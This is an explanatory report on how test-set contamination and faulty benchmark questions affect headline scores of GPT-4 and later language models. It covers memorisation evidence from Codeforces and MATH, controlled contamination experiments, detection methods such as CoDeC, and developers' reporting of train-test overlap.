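Some GSM-8K questions have a wrong official answer or no clear answer. Cobbe and colleagues put their share at 1.7%, and later estimates are similar or higher. *KisMATH* (2025) examined cases where OpenAI's o3 model disagreed with the official answer, and reports 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions among 1,000 test problems. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) estimates that about 5% of questions are faulty and introduces corrected "platinum" versions of GSM-8K and other benchmarks. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used patterns in models' answers to pick out suspicious questions for an expert to review, and reports that the platinum revision missed some faulty questions.

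If 5% of the questions are faulty, removing them could move GPT-4's 92.0% in either direction:

- If GPT-4 matched the official answer to every faulty question, its score on the rest is (92.0 − 5.0) / 95.0 = 91.6%.
- If it matched none of them, its score on the rest is 92.0 / 95.0 = 96.8%.

These errors also complicate the comparison with GSM1k. Scale AI discarded every problem on which its solvers disagreed, so GSM1k may have fewer errors than GSM-8K, and the faulty questions may have lowered GPT-4's GSM-8K score enough to hide some inflation. In the extreme case, if GPT-4 missed all of the faulty 5% and GSM1k has no errors, its 91.1% on GSM-8K would become 95.9% on the sound questions, 3.6 points above its GSM1k score. If only 2% are faulty, as the *KisMATH* count suggests, the gap would be at most 0.7 points. Testing the same version of GPT-4 on the platinum questions and GSM1k would measure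 the gap directly.

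## How much does contamination distort other headline scores?

OpenAI's report gives dozens of other scores for GPT-4, on exams, programming problems and academic benchmarks. The clearest evidence that GPT-4 memorized test material comes from programming contests.

### Codeforces problems before and after the cutoff

Codeforces is a website that hosts programming contests, so each of its problems has a date. Shortly after GPT-4's release, the engineer Horace He tried it on 20 problems from the easy category. It solved all 10 from before 2021 and none of the 10 recent ones. If both groups were equally hard for GPT-4, the chance of all ten successes falling in the older group would be about 1 in 185,000.

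Narayanan and Kapoor report in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* that GPT-4 regularly solved easy contest problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September, the month in which its training data ended. The drop is too sudden to be explained by the older problems being easier. When given only a problem's title, GPT-4 produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, although it had no internet access.

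Memorization did not affect OpenAI's published Codeforces rating for GPT-4, a conclusion Narayanan and Kapoor share. OpenAI tested the model on 10 recent contests of about six problems each, with 10 attempts per problem, and found no matches with the training data. GPT-4's rating was 392, below the 5th percentile of human contestants. Older contests would probably have produced a much higher, misleading rating.

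Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, write that OpenAI claimed state-of-the-art performance on Codeforces and that He's finding undermined the claim. OpenAI's own table of exam results contradicts this. They also argue that overlap statistics would have exposed the problem, but OpenAI published an overlap figure for Codeforces, and it was 0%. He's finding shows that GPT-4 had memorized contest problems, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had reported an inflated score.

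### Matched and unmatched exam questions

For most exams, OpenAI used the substring check to divide questions into matched and unmatched groups, because it could not separate old questions from new ones by date. It then compared GPT-4's scores on the two groups. On the multiple-choice part of the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, 39 of 100 questions matched. GPT-4 got 64.1% of these right and 83.6% of the others. Extrapolating from the unmatched questions alone would raise its LSAT score from 163 to 169. OpenAI reported the lower figure, as it did for every exam.

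Taken at face value, this would mean that seeing LSAT questions in training made GPT-4 worse at them. A difference in difficulty is more plausible. The gap between the two groups has two parts:

score on matched − score on unmatched = m + d

Here m is what exposure added to the score on the matched questions, and d is what the gap would have been without exposure. For the LSAT, m + d is −19.5 points. If exposure added nothing, the matched questions were 19.5 points harder for GPT-4. If they were 30 points harder, exposure added 10.5 points. OpenAI's figures are consistent with both cases. Testing a similar model that had seen neither group of questions could provide an estimate of d, but OpenAI reported no such comparison.

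The groups are also small, so the 95% interval for the LSAT gap runs from about 2 to 37 points. On the multiple-choice part of the AP English Literature exam, the gap goes the other way, with 75.6% on matched questions and 60.0% on the rest, but only 10 questions were unmatched. OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect overall because the differences were positive about as often as negative. That pattern makes a large, uniform benefit unlikely, but contamination could still have raised scores on particular exams.

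A match also does not mean that GPT-4 had seen the answer. OpenAI searched for the text of the question or its context, ignoring the answers and sometimes the answer options. If an exam quotes a published passage, the passage alone could produce a match.

On the programming test HumanEval, 25% of the problems matched. GPT-4 scored 67.0% overall and 65.58% on the unmatched problems, which implies about 71% on the matched ones. If the two groups were equally hard, contamination added about 1.4 points to the headline score. As with the LSAT, a difference in difficulty could make the true effect larger or smaller.

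### Adding test questions on purpose

Researchers can avoid this problem by controlling which questions a model sees. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues pretrained small models (34 to 344 million parameters) on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With up to 10 copies, the models solved almost none of the test problems. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped close to the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training data.

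The models had memorized the solutions. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero, however many copies of the originals the models had trained on. But contamination affected the models' text predictions well before it affected their scores. After training on a single copy, most models predicted the text of the test solutions better than the fitted trend suggests they could have with any amount of clean training.

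Schaeffer and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on MATH's training set, which is closer to what OpenAI disclosed. This improved predictions of the test solutions for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test set but worsened them for models that had seen more than 10, apparently because those models forgot some of what they had memorized. All of these models were far too weak to solve competition problems without memorizing them, so the thresholds don't apply to GPT-4. Larger models also gained more from a given number of copies.

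### Can a model forget a few exposures?

OpenAI described the benchmark problems as a tiny fraction of GPT-4's training. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence on how much such a small amount of data can matter. They trained models with up to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch, inserting some questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into the training data between 4 and 144 times and holding out others for comparison.

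A 774-million-parameter model scored 49.2% on the questions it had never seen and 64.8% on those it had seen four times. A single copy of 10,000 questions was an estimated 0.003% of its training data, so this large effect came from four copies that made up little more than 0.01%.

Further training can remove that effect. Bordt and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 124 million parameters, on all its benchmark questions during one early stretch. They then continued training on new text for five times the usually recommended amount of about 20 tokens per parameter. By the end, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on new ones. They also inserted four copies of four benchmarks into the training of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its scores rose by an average of 17 points, but 87% of the gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training.

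Whether GPT-4 forgot its benchmark problems depends on facts that OpenAI has not published, including the model's size, the amount of training data and when the problems appeared in training. Bordt and colleagues found that memory was strongest for questions spread evenly through training, and that forgetting levelled off when a model was trained repeatedly on the same text instead of new text. They measured memory for particular questions, but a model could forget a question and still be better at problems of that kind.

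Later training can also restore an advantage from contamination that seems to have disappeared. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained two versions of each of four open models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on another 25 billion tokens. For only one version, they put five copies of the GSM-8K test set, and of a programming test, MBPP, into the first 2 billion tokens. The contaminated models scored higher at first, but by the end the two versions scored about the same.

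They then trained both versions further on the benchmarks' training sets, which contained no leaked questions. The contaminated models pulled ahead again, by more than 2 points in nearly every case and by up to 4. After supervised fine-tuning, the advantage appeared only on the benchmarks that had leaked. After reinforcement learning, a smaller advantage also appeared on altered questions, so those models may have learned something general from the leak.

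Single results from this experiment are weak evidence. For models that solve about 60% of GSM-8K's 1,319 test questions, the 95% margin of error on a difference is nearly 4 points, and the published intervals leave out variation between training runs. The consistency across models is more convincing. The finding also makes the GSM1k result more reassuring, because Scale AI tested GPT-4 after its later training, when a hidden advantage from leaked questions should have had a chance to reappear.

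### Leaks during fine-tuning

Leaks late in training can have much larger effects. In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, researchers at Zhejiang University fine-tuned three open models on 660 GSM-8K test questions for five passes and held out the other 659. They then sampled 50 answers to every test question. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average chance of a correct answer rose from about 22% to 54%. If the whole gain came from the leaked half, the chance on those questions rose by about 65 percentage points.

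They repeated the experiment with paraphrased questions that kept the original numbers and answers, then tested the models on the original wording. By their measure of how far each question's chance of a correct answer had moved, the paraphrased leaks distorted Llama 2's results 78% as much as exact leaks did, and the other two models' results 70% and 89% as much. The paraphrases had most of the effect of exact copies, though these ratios are probably somewhat too high. The measure counts falls as well as rises, and the contaminated models' extra training could have changed their answers in other ways.

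In Schaeffer's experiment, by contrast, rewording the questions removed the whole benefit. The two results are compatible because Schaeffer's small models had learned strings of text, while the fine-tuned models could already solve some grade-school problems and connect a paraphrase with the original.

### Signs of MATH in models from 2024 to 2026

For most released models, outsiders can't inspect the training data and have to look for traces of it in the model's behaviour. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, showed models the beginning of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH test problems, and let them continue. One prompt stopped at "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model, completed the question exactly, asking when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then answered it correctly. (The exponent n must divide 24, which leaves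 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 24, so the answer is 7.)

When given the first 60% of each MATH test problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the rate was 0.0% for both models. The difference is hard to explain unless Qwen's training data contained the MATH test problems. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports a similar contrast for the larger Qwen2.5-32B, with 60.0% on MATH-500 and 3.3% on problems from a 2025 competition.

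This contamination may have misled other researchers. Several groups had reported that reinforcement learning improved Qwen's MATH-500 score even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect, then repeated the training with newly generated arithmetic problems. This time, only correct rewards produced steady gains. They concluded that random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve memorized answers. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also found signs of contamination in Qwen2.5's mathematics results, but noted that models can do well on a task without having seen the test. The completion rates show that Qwen had memorized many problems, but they don't show how many it could have solved anyway.

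Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, developed a test called CoDeC, which works as follows:

1. Measure how probable the model finds the text of a benchmark item, x.
2. Put another item from the same benchmark in front of x and measure again.
3. Calculate Δ(x), the average log-probability of x's tokens with the extra item minus the average without it.
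4. Repeat for every item. The score is the percentage of items for which Δ(x) is below zero.

Adding an example from a benchmark to the prompt usually helps a model that doesn't know the benchmark's style. A model that has trained on the benchmark has little to learn from the example, and the extra text can disrupt what it has memorized. On a test for this effect, one Qwen 2.5 model scored 100% on GSM-8K's training set and 27% on its test set. Alibaba had deliberately trained on the training set and removed questions that overlapped heavily with the test set. The result shows that a developer can train heavily on one part of a benchmark without the other part showing the same signs. OpenAI describes much the same practice for GPT-4.

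Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, used CoDeC to compare four open models with Pythia-1.4B, whose training data predates both benchmarks:

| Model | MATH | GSM-8K |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B (reference) | 14.9% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B (Google) | 26.3% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B (Alibaba) | 45.9% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct (Meta) | 51.2% | 34.9% |
| Falcon3-3B Instruct (Technology Innovation Institute) | 70.8% | 78.1% |

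All four models scored well above the reference, which suggests that they had trained on MATH problems or very similar material. The scores don't establish the stronger conclusion drawn by Senatorov and colleagues, that models can solve much of the MATH test set by recall. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign and found that unseen data can score as high as 60%. Senatorov and colleagues also used 9,951 MATH problems, nearly twice as many as the official test set contains, so they evidently pooled training and test problems. Some or all of the signal could therefore come from the training set, which developers may legitimately use.

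Contamination has also changed how OpenAI reports its own results. In February 2026 the company published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, which called this widely used programming benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The other reason for the change was faulty tests. OpenAI had examined 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and faulty tests could account for much of the remaining 19.1%.

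### How many developers report overlap?

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues reviewed the main models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024. Nine developers gave outsiders enough information to judge how much test data was in the training data. Four had released the training data, and the other five, including OpenAI for GPT-4, had published overlap figures and their method for measuring them. The other 21 reported scores on public tests without adequate information about overlap. The review proposes that developers publish overlap figures with their scores, as statisticians publish confidence intervals.

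The review's standard for inclusion was low. It did not assess the quality of each developer's method, and GPT-4 qualified with a check that can miss reworded questions. The review also counted only overlap with test data, so a developer could qualify without stating whether it had trained on a benchmark's training set, which is the information readers most need to interpret GPT-4's 92.0%.

### Private and newly written tests

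Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2023 that only fresh exams for each new model, or entirely private ones, could rule out contamination. OpenAI's report includes one private test, a set of HellaSwag questions that the benchmark's makers keep secret. GPT-4 scored 95.3% on those and 95.6% on public questions that OpenAI had kept out of training. The close agreement is good evidence that leaks did not inflate the HellaSwag score.

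If a test is kept secret, others have to take the owner's word that its questions are sound, unless the owner shares them with a trusted third party. The questions may not stay secret, because testing a model through a company's API sends them to that company, which could store them and train later models on them.

New questions stay unseen only until later models train on them. Test makers can keep adding questions, as LiveBench does, but this costs money and makes scores from different years hard to compare. Scale AI spent $180,000 on GSM1k, about $150 for each of the 1,205 problems it kept, even though they were grade-school problems. Programs can generate unlimited new problems cheaply, as Wu and colleagues did, but theirs were long arithmetic expressions that tested little besides arithmetic.

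An easier precaution is a canary string, a unique marker that test makers put in their files so that developers can find those files and remove them from training data. BIG-bench introduced the idea, but parts of it still ended up in GPT-4's training data. The marker doesn't help if copies of a test circulate without it or if developers don't look for it.

Replacing a contaminated test can also introduce new errors. After recommending SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI audited it and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.
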